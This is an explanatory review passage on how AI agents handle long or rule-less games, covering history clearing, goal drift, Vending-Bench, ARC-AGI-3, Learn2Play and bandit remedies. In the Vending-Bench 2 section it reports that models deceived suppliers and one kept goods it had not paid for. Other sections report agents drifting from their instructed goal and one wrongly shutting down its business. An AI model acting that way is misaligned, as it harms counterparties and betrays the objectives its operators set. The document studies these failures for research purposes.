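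## Testing long games and unfamiliar games

An agent can also get worse during a game in which nothing has changed. Suppose an agent runs a small shop for a simulated year. On day 60 it learns that its usual supplier charges twice as much as another one, but on day 150 it is still ordering from the usual supplier. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The harness has cut or compressed the history, so the cheaper price is no longer in the prompt.
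- The cheaper price is in the prompt, but the model doesn't use it.
- The prompt is full of the agent's own orders to the usual supplier, and the model copies them.
- The agent has drifted from its objective and is now trying to keep the shelves full rather than make money.

A longer history would help if the price was missing from the shorter one, but it could hurt if the model is copying itself. We can't tell which problem the agent has from the length of the game. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) separates three properties that researchers often confuse: how many steps a task requires, how much text a model can take in at once, and whether the system keeps information from one step or session to the next. A harness can use summaries to keep the prompt short during a very long task. A model that accepts a very long prompt may still start each session with no information from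 earlier ones.

### Changing one thing at a time

A tester can tell the explanations apart by copying the game state at the moment of the mistake, changing one part of the prompt and letting the agent choose again.

| Possible cause | Change that tests it |
|---|---|
| Lost feedback | Look for the cheaper price in the prompt. If it is missing, put the original message back. |
| Unused feedback | If the price is there, leave the history alone and add a line stating which supplier is cheaper. |
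| Imitation | Replace the agent's own messages with a plain log of the same prices, orders and deliveries. |
| Lost objective | Leave the history alone and repeat the objective at the end of the prompt. |

If only one of the changes makes the agent switch suppliers, the cause which that change tests becomes more likely. The tester should also rerun some unchanged copies, because an agent with some randomness in its output may switch anyway. Deleting the whole history is a poor test because it removes old feedback and the agent's own messages together, and it makes the objective a larger share of what remains.

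*LUMINA* (Rakhsha, Hehn and colleagues, 2026) made similar changes in three simple games where a computer can work out the right move at every step. It mostly used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which reasoned briefly before each move with their extended thinking mode off. In one condition, the prompt stated the exact current position. In another, it also dropped the rest of the history. Although the position contains everything a player needs, dropping the history helped only the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hurt those with 14 and 32 billion. The larger models apparently got something useful from the history, perhaps examples of their own correct reasoning.

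The same experiments show that an agent can lose a long game without playing worse as the game goes on. In some settings, the models chose a correct move more than 60% of the time but almost never finished the task. If one mistake is fatal and a player makes the right move 99% of the time, it will survive 100 steps in 37% of games and 500 steps in less than 1%. A tester should check that mistakes are more frequent late in the game than early before looking for a cause of decline.

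### Copying its own earlier moves

*Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, February 2026) describes how a growing history can lead a model to repeat itself. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and attention weights determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Wan, Cao and colleagues found that the tenth token of a reply, for example, gave unusually high weight to tokens near the tenth position in the agent's earlier replies. They call this pattern conversational inertia. It would be expected if the model were treating its own replies as worked examples to imitate.

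As the history grew, attention to the agent's earlier replies rose steadily, while attention to the incoming results stayed about the same and attention to the original instructions fell. Unlike perseveration, inertia can build up in a game that never changes.

Wan and colleagues compared four ways of handling the history in eight environments, including mazes, household tasks, online shopping and the number puzzle 2048. A sliding window kept the last six rounds. Periodic clearing deleted all but the latest round each time the history reached 12 rounds. The fourth method did the same but added a summary of the deleted rounds. The table gives average scores from runs without extended reasoning, at a temperature of 0.8.

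| Model | Full history | Last six rounds | Periodic clearing | Clearing plus summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 | 57.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 | 67.5 |

The sliding window and periodic clearing leave about the same amount of history in the prompt on average. Clearing may do better because the agent regularly has almost none of its old replies left to copy, which gives it a chance to break out of a loop. Qwen3-8B's score in the maze rose from 39 with the full history to 83 with clearing. The summaries added little or nothing, so much of the benefit people attribute to them may come from deleting the old replies.

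Clearing the history can also lower scores. GPT-4o mini did better with its full history on the household tasks (62.0 against 54.5) and the shopping tasks (45.5 against 39.8), probably because it needed information from early rounds. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend adjusting the amount of clearing to the task.

The scores alone don't prove that imitation was the problem. Each deleted round contained both the agent's reply and its result, so the models may have been distracted by old results. A training experiment gives somewhat better evidence. Wan and colleagues had Qwen3-8B choose moves from the same positions with a long history and a short one, then trained it to prefer the short-history moves, without telling it which moves had earned more. With periodic clearing, its average score rose from 68.9 to 72.5, and the copying pattern in its attention weakened by about a tenth.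 The same training raised Llama's score only from 59.2 to 59.8. All three models are small or old, so the size of the effect in current agents is unknown.

### Losing the objective

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used a simulated investment fund to measure how far an agent departs from its instructions. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start, told the agent to maximise profit. News and messages from stakeholders then pressed it to invest in low-emission companies instead, which were less profitable. The researchers measured drift at step $t$ as

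$$D_t = 0.5 - 0.5 \cdot \frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the instructed goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that work against it, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. A fund with 80% in profitable stocks and 20% in low-emission ones has a drift of 0.2.

GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps, while GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift. Menon and colleagues then gave the newer models a 30-step history in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and let them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the non-thinking version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly drifted further. The reasoning models drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. The instructions were identical in both tests, so the inherited history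 caused the difference, and some of what looks like a lost objective is imitation of earlier steps.

In another experiment, each model pursued profit for 15 steps, and then the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt to reducing emissions while keeping the history. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking kept pursuing profit. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. This test is useful for any long game, because an agent that ignores a new objective may also be following the old one mostly out of habit.

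Testers also need to check whether an agent acts on the objective it states. In a version that deliberately changed the goal partway through, several models identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the stocks they had bought for the old one. Unclear instructions also caused part of the drift. GPT-5-mini drifted when the prompt didn't say that the budget included stocks the model already held, and stopped drifting when the prompt said so.

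### A vending machine for thousands of steps

These investment games lasted at most a few dozen steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested much longer runs of up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with \$500 and a vending machine, and had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and pay \$2 a day. The prompt held only the most recent 30,000 tokens, or roughly 22,000 words, but the agent could save notes and look them up later.

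Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average net worth of \$2,218 over five runs, and the reasoning model o3-mini averaged \$907. One person who played for five hours finished with \$844. In its best run, Claude learned from feedback by tracking daily sales of each product and working out that it sold more at weekends. But both models also had runs in which they sold nothing.

In Claude's shortest run, the agent believed that an order had arrived before it had, and couldn't restock the machine. It also thought that ten days without sales would end the game, when the rule was ten days of failing to pay the \$2 fee. After about 18 simulated days it announced that the business had closed, and when the fee kept appearing, it tried to contact the FBI.

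Backlund and Petersson found no clear correlation between the breakdowns and the point at which the prompt filled up, and they conclude that memory limits probably weren't the cause. This is good evidence against the idea that agents collapse when the harness first starts cutting the history. It is weaker evidence that lost feedback played no part, because once the prompt is full, the harness drops something at every step, and any of those losses could matter later. Saved notes weren't a reliable safeguard either, because Claude wrote long daily summaries and never looked them up. Identifying the cause of a particular breakdown would require checking which messages were in the prompt when it began.

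*Vending-Bench 2* is Andon Labs' harder version of its original Vending-Bench. A run lasts a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and only the final bank balance counts toward the score. Suppliers may cheat, deliver late or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders than in the original.

GPT-6 Astra leads with an average of \$15,515. The newest results, from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), dated 24 September, are \$14,428 for GPT-6 Sol, \$10,537 for Grok 4.7 and \$9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5. The older Claude Opus 5 averaged \$11,182, but the difference between the two Claude models may be luck, because each model had only five or six runs and the margin on Opus 5's average is about \$2,100.

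According to Andon Labs, the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of getting worse. The breakdowns of 2025 are therefore a poor guide to the strongest agents of late 2026. However, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about \$63,000, four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

A high balance can also come from good bargaining, general business knowledge or even dishonesty, so it isn't a clean measure of learning. All three models in the September test deceived suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. A tester could measure how much an agent benefits from its history by handing the business to a fresh copy of the agent halfway through the year, with the same cash and stock but no record of the first six months. If the fresh copy earned as much as the original from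 then on, that would suggest the history helped little.

### Games without instructions

A model already knows a lot about shops before it runs one. The organisation ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-3 to remove the advantage of such prior knowledge as far as possible. It consists of 135 handmade, turn-based games, each with several levels and no instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. At least two people without special training have solved each game.

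The benchmark scores how few actions an agent uses as well as whether it completes each level. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and recorded how many actions each needed per level. The human baseline for a level is the median among the people who completed it, which is stricter than a typical person's performance because it leaves out those who gave up. If the baseline is 40 actions, an agent that needs 80 has used twice as much experience and gets less credit, so blind trial and error lowers its score. Only actions in the game count, so thinking longer between them does not.

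When ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026, frontier models scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. To see why the models failed, the researchers wrote down a correct strategy for each game, used AI coding agents to compare it with the models' reasoning in 160 recorded games, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5's normal runs didn't reveal its reasoning, so its explanations come from separate runs in which the researchers asked it for more commentary.

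Models most often failed by identifying what an action did without working out how to use it to reach the goal. In one game, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one action rotated a bucket, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never combined the two into a plan to turn the bucket and reproduce the target picture. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout and used its actions to test that wrong idea.

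The third failure is the most relevant to learning from reward. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. The level was forgiving enough that the model won anyway, which reinforced its false belief. The next level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept a version of its original theory and never recovered. A tester who sees an agent pass the first level should therefore ask it to predict the result of a new action before concluding that it understands the game.

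The two models also failed in different ways, which their scores don't show. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas, including some correct ones, but kept reconsidering and didn't commit to a plan. These are descriptions of typical runs, because ARC Prize doesn't report how often each failure occurred.

### From under 1% to 99.9%

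GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the benchmark in September 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its scores on the semi-private games with two harnesses. With the Standard harness, the model selects what to carry forward by writing notes for itself. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations with the provider's own method.

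| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the Standard harness, the score rose from 0.43% for GPT-5.5 to 62.7%, a gain that came from the model. Switching to the Provider Adapter harness raised the score to 99.9% and reduced the cost of the best result from about \$26,000 to about \$19,000.

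The harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With no reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness. A likely explanation is that the Provider Adapter preserved more of what had happened in the game than Astra's own notes did. Hidden reasoning can hardly explain the score, since there should have been little or none to keep. If so, most failures under the Standard harness happened because Astra lost feedback, and they are weak evidence of how well it uses feedback it still has.

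With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to remain a clear difference between people and AI. Astra kept unusually compact notes, recording object positions, rules and unfinished plans in a shorthand it invented, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It could evidently reduce its observations to a working theory, which GPT-5.5 had struggled to do.

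ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a harness that let it run its own code. Astra wrote maze solvers, simulations of the game and programs to check its predictions. These results measure the model and its tools together, whereas the human players had no code tools. The games are also narrower than most real work, because they have fixed goals and the same action always has the same effect. The results show that a current agent can quickly learn unfamiliar rules from clear feedback, but not whether it can learn from noisy feedback, which bandit tasks test.

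### Playing the same game again

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents improve over repeated attempts. The researchers wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one office game, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch rather than by working hard. An agent plays 15 of the games five times and the five hardest games ten times, and the researchers repeat the whole sequence three times from scratch. Ten games are identical at every attempt. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change but the rules stay the same, so a memorised list of moves won't work.

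Scores are percentages of a reference score for each game, usually the best possible score. The hard games count three times as much as the others. The gain in the table is the average score of the last two or three attempts minus the average of the first two or three. All agents used their default reasoning settings. OpenCode, Claude Code and Codex are harnesses for coding agents.

| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Gain |
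|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | +27.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, OpenCode | 72.5 | 51.1 | +25.2 |
| GPT-5 Mini, OpenCode | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, no memory between attempts | 53.4 | 36.6 | −5.1 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |
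| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |

The agent with no memory between attempts is the most useful comparison. Its best attempt averaged 53.4, although it couldn't learn from one attempt to the next. An agent that tries a game five or ten times will sometimes do well by chance, so a high best score is weak evidence of learning. The gain is better evidence, since it was negative without memory and above 20 for the strongest agents.

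The harness made a large difference here too. Switching from OpenCode to Codex raised GPT-5.6 Sol's best score from 57.0 to 74.3 and its gain from 14.5 to 22.2.

The paper emphasises that the best people scored higher than any agent, but the average student scored well below most of the agents. The best human scores come from the top player in each game out of 21 to 30 college students, so together they describe a hypothetical person who is the best at every game. The paper also reports that after a setback, good human players set a new personal best 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents using Claude Opus 5. The human figure is based on only 39 setbacks, so the difference could easily be chance.

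The games with changing details help to show whether an agent has learned a rule or is repeating a habit. In one, the player serves dishes to a king and has to infer his tastes. In three of five attempts, GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at every banquet, even though the menu changed and the king sometimes refused the dish. Kimi K3 compared the dishes the king had accepted, concluded that sourness didn't matter, and then tested temperature and salt.

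To measure this effect, Li and colleagues also ran the games with changing details in a version where the details stayed fixed. Claude Sonnet 5 improved by 4.9 points per attempt when the details were fixed, but only 2.2 when they changed. Claude Opus 5's rate fell less, from 4.1 to 3.5. Sonnet 5 had apparently relied more than Opus 5 on details that didn't carry over.

### Why a summary can help in one game and hurt in another

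Summarised histories seemed to help GPT-4 and Qwen3-32B in bandits, where a short table can keep everything that matters. If an option wins with a fixed probability $p$, the probability of any particular sequence of $s$ wins and $f$ losses is

$$p^s(1-p)^f$$

This formula doesn't depend on the order of the rounds, so a table of win and loss counts for each option supports the same conclusions about $p$ as the full list. The harness can calculate this table without error.

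In an unfamiliar game, nobody can prepare such a table in advance, because the player doesn't yet know what to count. The model has to guess which details matter and write the summary itself. In one Learn2Play game, the player combines gems to make more valuable ones. Claude Opus 5 combined jade with opal and got worthless slag. It was using EvoTest, which rewrites the agent's instructions after each attempt, and the new instructions prohibited any combination of gems in the two higher tiers. These included many combinations it hadn't tested, one of which would have worked. Its scores over five attempts were 46, 81, 83, 83 and 83.

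If there were six such gems, they would make 15 pairs, and the failure would rule out only one pair. The original record keeps that fact. The rule replaces it with a much stronger claim and prevents the agent from collecting the evidence that would refute that claim.

Li and colleagues compared keeping full records with several methods that process them. The table shows the gain for each of three models and the best attempt averaged across them.

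| What the agent keeps between attempts | Kimi K3, gain | Claude Opus 5, gain | GPT-5 Mini, gain | Best attempt, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | +16.9 | +11.4 | +5.9 | 57.6 |
| Written lessons (Reflexion) | +14.8 | +11.6 | +3.6 | 60.0 |
| Reasoning lessons (ReasoningBank) | +8.3 | +12.3 | −0.4 | 57.3 |
| Rewritten instructions (EvoTest) | +1.8 | +9.4 | +7.4 | 58.7 |
| Workflows from successful attempts (AWM) | +4.8 | +0.7 | −2.9 | 51.3 |
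| Nothing | +0.3 | −5.1 | −0.1 | 52.3 |

Full records had the largest gain on average, but they clearly beat every other method only with Kimi K3. Reflexion reached higher best scores than full records with the other two models. The results support the claim that full records can beat summaries, but not that they usually do. Workflows from successful attempts did worst, which fits the idea that failures contain information worth keeping.

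An agent with a full record can still form false rules. With OpenCode, which keeps earlier attempts available in the same session, Claude Opus 5 also saw a combination fail in the gem game and wrote "never combine tier-3 gems". It then repeated a plan worth 426 points in a game where 791 were possible. The researchers say the gem example doesn't prove that compression caused the difference between the methods.

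*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, October 2026) tested the effect of stored rules more directly. Its agents carried memory from one task to the next rather than through one long game. The tasks were text versions of household chores, online shopping and science experiments, and the models were Llama-4-Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma-4-31B. After ten rounds of collecting experience, the agents attempted new tasks with their memory frozen.

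Agents that stored only raw records succeeded 53.5% of the time, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only rules and summaries and 49.3% for agents that stored both. Adding rules and summaries to the raw records therefore made the agents worse on average. The paper's title goes too far if it suggests that memory itself was harmful, because agents with no memory of earlier tasks averaged only about 41%.

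The researchers suggest that an agent can relearn its own mistakes. When it stores and follows a mistaken rule, its next record contains actions based on that rule. When the agent draws new lessons from that record, it may arrive at the same rule again, even if someone has deleted the original. The researchers found statistical associations between older and newer faulty rules that fit this account, but these can't show that one caused the other.

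Their alternative is to store only the raw records, write guidance for each new task when it seems useful, and then discard it. This raised average success to 59.9%. Part of the improvement may come from the system learning which kind of guidance suits which task. To isolate the effect of storage, the researchers compared agents that discarded their guidance with agents that kept it for later tasks. Llama-4-Scout completed 54.7% of the household tasks when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it kept it. For Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%. Discarding the guidance also improved the two models' success on the shopping tasks, by 12 and 7 percentage points. The harm therefore came from reusing guidance on later tasks, not from writing it.

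## Improving an agent that uses feedback badly

A tester who knows where an agent goes wrong can change what the model sees, give part of the decision to an algorithm, or train the model. Writing a new prompt takes almost no effort, while training needs access to the weights, so it makes sense to begin with the smallest change that addresses the fault.

| What the agent does wrong | Remedy to try first |
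|---|---|
| Copies its own failed attempts | Leave failures out of the prompt, or clear old rounds |
| Miscounts a long history | Supply totals or a code tool |
| Never tries some of the options | List the untried ones, or have the harness play each option once |
| Works out the right choice but makes another | Have the harness act on the calculation |
| Gives up on a good option after bad luck | Let a bandit rule choose, or train the model and check for suffix failures |

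Most of the evidence comes from small or old models, such as Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A model from late 2026 may benefit much less from the same fixes, or may not have the problem.

### Dropping failed attempts from the prompt

The bank-message experiment by Monea and colleagues is the clearest case of a prompt change that turned failure into success. When the harness kept every guess in the prompt, the models barely improved. The version that raised Qwen2.5-7B to 72.2% accuracy across 77 categories worked as follows:

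1. The harness keeps a store of messages that the model has sorted correctly.
2. When a new message arrives, the harness goes through the store and puts each entry in the prompt with a probability of 10%.
3. The model sees this sample and guesses the category of the new message.
4. If the guess is right, it goes into the store. If it is wrong, the harness discards it.

When the store holds 500 successes, each prompt includes a new random sample of about 50. This sampling is how the agent explores. The model's guess depends on which examples are in the prompt, so it may guess differently on a type of message it got wrong earlier. Keeping all the successes and raising the temperature to 2 also worked, but accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly before recovering.

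Keeping every guess fails because most early guesses are wrong. A model that starts at 6% accuracy misses about 15 of its first 16, so nearly every line in its history pairs a message with the wrong category. Each wrong guess rules out only one of 77 categories, and a model that treats the history as worked examples will copy the mistakes. Random selection made the failures less harmful, and the model still learned something when the store included them, though less than from successes alone. The models answered without written reasoning, and the researchers suggest that explicit reasoning may be necessary to learn from errors.

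In another task with 150 categories, the researchers replaced the category names with labels such as "label5". Llama 3.1 8B still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% using only its own successes, so the gains didn't come only from the meaning of the names. Without rewards, the model didn't improve.

Deleting failures from the prompt suits tasks in which a right answer stays right, but it would be a serious mistake in a game of chance. Suppose an agent has pressed Red 40 times and won 12, and pressed Blue 10 times and won 6. Blue has won twice as often per press. If the harness deletes the losses, the prompt shows only 12 wins for Red and 6 for Blue, and the agent cannot calculate how often each button wins.

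### Keeping every attempt, with a score

Song and colleagues did the opposite and kept all the failures. One of their tasks was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote a solution in steps and then, given a second prompt, rated each step from 0 (24 is now impossible) to 3 (24 is certain). The harness put the solution and its ratings in the next prompt, with no comments on what had gone wrong. It alternated between telling the model to write something different from every earlier attempt and telling it to write the best answer it could, based on the attempts with the highest ratings.

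After 50 attempts per problem, GPT-4.1 had solved 90% of the problems. It solved 84% when it decided for itself whether to explore. Two methods that gave it written criticism of its attempts reached 44% and 47%, and 50 independent attempts reached 49%. These figures count a problem as solved if any attempt was correct, so they overstate how well an agent would do if it had to commit to one answer and couldn't check it.

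GPT-4.1 solved 6% of the problems with a single step-by-step attempt. If every problem had the same 6% chance on each attempt, 50 independent attempts would solve about 95% of them. They solved about half that many, so the model must have kept failing in similar ways on many problems. Seeing its old attempts probably helped it try something else, which it could do without learning anything from the ratings.

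The ratings seem to have helped GPT-4.1, which did worse without them even with a prompt to try something different each time. Given what Kwon and colleagues found with false rewards, a tester should still try false ratings on any agent that keeps a record of its attempts and their scores.

Failures were useful here partly because a failed solution, like a failed program, may contain usable parts. The prompt also included instructions for using failures. Results fell when the prompt included only the last three attempts.

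### Letting the harness make the first choices

Neither kind of prompt helps much if the agent never tries the best option. In *LLMs Are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) found that Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open-weight model from 2024, tried an average of 6.5 of ten buttons in 50 rounds when it could reason briefly in writing. Without reasoning, the 2-, 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions all tried about a quarter of the buttons.

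Having the harness press every button once at the start lowered regret substantially. The paper concludes that these models choose well once they have enough information, and that their main problem is failing to collect it. This remedy takes so little effort that it is worth trying first, as long as there are far fewer options than rounds. However, it doesn't protect against bad luck. The greedy rule also starts by trying every option, and it still abandoned the best one in almost half of its games in the standard five-button test.

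### Who should do the arithmetic and who should choose

A harness can go further and calculate everything a bandit rule would use. In every round, *EVOLVE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) gave Gemini 1.5 models each option's estimated payoff and the bonus UCB would add for uncertainty. To play as well as UCB, the model only had to add the two numbers for each option and pick the option with the highest total.

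The researchers compared players by win rate, the share of comparisons with other players in the same game that a player wins. A player wins a comparison if its total reward over 30 runs is significantly higher than the other player's. In ordinary bandits, UCB's win rate was 90.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 45.5% with a raw list of rounds and 59.6% with the two numbers, no better than its 60.0% with plain averages. The numbers helped much more in a film-recommendation task, where the best choice depended on the user and the model would otherwise have had to estimate that relationship itself. Pro's win rate in that task rose from 7.1% to 64.3%, compared with 96.4% for the algorithm that supplied the numbers.

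So even with the arithmetic done for it, the model chose worse than the algorithm that did the arithmetic. If the harness already has both numbers, the designer gains nothing by asking the model to add them. The model should do something the algorithm can't, such as suggesting options or judging text.

DORA Explorer, which Gurjar and colleagues designed, has the model suggest options and leaves the choice to a rule. The model lists up to 20 candidate actions, and the harness scores each one by how likely the model was to write it:

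$$s(a) = 0.8\,\tilde{\mu}(a) - 0.2\,\tilde{\sigma}^2(a)$$

Here $\tilde{\mu}(a)$ is the average log-probability of the tokens in action $a$ and $\tilde{\sigma}^2(a)$ is their variance, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the candidates. The variance term lowers the score of actions with one very unlikely word, since such actions are often malformed. The harness then picks an action with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s(a)}$, so raising $\lambda$ concentrates the choices on the top candidate.

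In the bandit test, $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 40 over the game, slowly at first. If the model scores one of five buttons at 0.8 and the others at −0.2, the agent's chance of picking the highest-scoring button is 20% at the start, about a third after a quarter of the game and 84% at the halfway point. Unlike a fixed temperature, this schedule forces the agent to explore early and settle on a button later.

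With this rule, Llama 3.1 8B had no suffix failures in 20 games of 500 rounds, and its regret was 28.7. Lowering the temperature during the game also eliminated suffix failures, but regret was higher, at 37.2. UCB had the lowest regret, 17.6, probably because rewards affect the choice under DORA's rule only through the model's preferences. If the model misinterprets the history, the rule will eventually commit to the wrong button.

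DORA is more useful in games where nobody can list the options in advance. In text adventures, the model also decides when to explore, and the harness removes actions the model has already tried in the same situation. In TextWorld, a set of cooking games, Mistral Small 22B scored 74% with DORA, up from 62% with a plain prompt. With DORA, Llama 3.1 8B repeated an action in the same situation 185 times, compared with over 600 times with any of the other prompts. It reached something new within three steps after 19.5% of those repeats, compared with at most 3.6% with the other prompts.

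Choosing randomly from the same candidates did worse than a plain prompt, so variety alone doesn't explain the gains. Llama 3.1 8B did better with an ordinary reasoning prompt than with this method in two of the five sets of games. In one of those, the longest and hardest set, no model scored above 6% with any method. The method requires the probabilities the model assigns to its words, which most companies don't provide for their closed models.

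### When an agent doesn't need a language model

The model can also estimate payoffs while a bandit rule chooses among the options. In *When Do We Need LLMs?*, Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026) asked a model several times to predict the reward of each option. They used the average of its answers, $\hat{\mu}_a$, as the estimate and their standard deviation, $\hat{\sigma}_a$, as the uncertainty. The rule then picked the option with the highest $\hat{\mu}_a + \hat{\sigma}_a$.

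This uncertainty measures how much the model's repeated predictions differ, whereas UCB's measures how little evidence there is about an option. If the model gives the same wrong prediction every time, $\hat{\sigma}_a$ is zero, so it does not encourage trying that option again.

The researchers tested the idea with small Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The table shows regret in a simulated film-recommendation task, averaged over five runs. LinUCB is a version of UCB that predicts each option's reward with a linear formula.

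| Player | Reward follows a linear formula | Reward follows a formula with breaks | Reward depends on features of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 37 | 182 | 10.2 |
| Model chooses | 190 | 347 | 11.5 |
| Model estimates options one at a time, rule chooses | 54 | 150 | 17.2 |
| Model estimates all options together, rule chooses | 66 | 150 | 2.6 |
| Random choice | 256 | 297 | 27.6 |

In the two numerical versions in the table, letting the model choose worked poorly, and in one of them it did worse than choosing randomly. Having the model estimate the rewards and letting a rule choose worked much better. But in another numerical version, with a quadratic or cubic formula, letting the model choose gave the lowest average regret of any method. The model was most clearly worth using when the reward depended on features of the text, and then only when it judged all the options together.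 With 77 similar options, joint estimates did badly and this advantage disappeared.

The paper turns these results into a two-step test for deciding whether to use a language model. The first step is to ask whether predicting the reward requires judgement about what a text means. If it clearly does, a language model is probably worth using, and if the reward depends only on numbers, an ordinary bandit algorithm is enough. If the answer is unclear, the second step is to convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and run LinUCB on embeddings of different lengths. If LinUCB's accuracy comes close to the language model's, the language model isn't worth its cost.

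Short embeddings of 2 to 16 numbers let LinUCB learn quickly but limited its final accuracy. With longer embeddings of up to 768 numbers, it learned more slowly but reached higher accuracy. On the bank messages, simple algorithms like this often matched or beat the language models. The improvement that Monea and colleagues achieved is good evidence about what models can learn from a prompt, but a bank that only wanted to sort its messages could use a much cheaper algorithm.

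### Calculating one choice and making another

Sometimes an algorithm can't take over, because the agent has to work in many different situations with no obvious list of options or numerical reward. Training is then more attractive, but it helps to know what the training has to correct. Schmied and colleagues studied two habits in Gemma 2 that look similar in the model's behavior.

The first is frequency bias, a tendency to repeat whichever action is most common in the history, regardless of its reward. The researchers wrote histories of random play with ten buttons and then repeated the last action up to 100 more times. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent action 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it was greedy, usually choosing the button with the best result so far.

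The second is a gap between reasoning and action. The researchers told the 27-billion-parameter model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the value for every button and then act on the results. It identified the right button in its calculations 87% of the time. But when its calculations were correct, it chose the best of the buttons it had already tried 64% of the time, and the button with the highest calculated value only about a quarter of the time.

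The definitions explain much of this gap. If the best button overall differs from the best one tried so far, it must be one the model has never tried. So in most of these cases, the model calculated that it should press a new button and then pressed one it had already tried. As before, it explored too little, even after it had written the correct answer.

A harness that read the model's calculated UCB values and chose the option with the highest one would have followed UCB in 87% of rounds, without any training. This doesn't show that the model "knew" the right choice, since it was instructed to calculate the values and may have given them little weight, but that distinction hardly matters to a designer.

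### Training on the play of an algorithm

Nie and colleagues also trained models to imitate UCB. They had UCB play 50 games, wrote out its history before each choice, and adjusted the weights of Gemini 1.5 Flash to make UCB's next choice more likely. The model never saw an explanation of the algorithm. Its win rate in ordinary bandits rose from 27.7% to 65.6%, which was higher than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro achieved without this training but still below UCB's 90.6%.

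The better format for the history depended on the task. For ordinary bandits, training on raw lists of rounds gave 65.6%, while training on processed histories gave only 28.3%. For film recommendations, raw lists gave 28.6% and histories with UCB's calculations gave 89.3%. Both results would have been hard to predict from general principles, so a developer should try more than one format before concluding that training doesn't work.

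A version that takes fewer resources puts five of UCB's games in the prompt as examples. With the best format, this raised Flash's win rate to 50.2% but made Pro worse.

### Training on rewards

Imitation requires a good algorithm to imitate, and most games don't have one. Schmied and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2 on its own reasoning. In each round, the model wrote up to 256 tokens of reasoning and a choice. Training made the reasoning and choices that led to higher rewards more likely, and penalized answers that didn't name a valid button.

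After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons that the smallest model tried had risen by 12 percentage points, and its regret had fallen. The model explored less at first, so a developer who stopped after 10,000 updates would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the effect of training. Training also weakened the model's frequency bias, its tendency to copy the most frequent action in the history. When the history repeated an action at most ten times, the share of choices that did so fell from 70% to 35%, but it stayed high after long runs of repetition.

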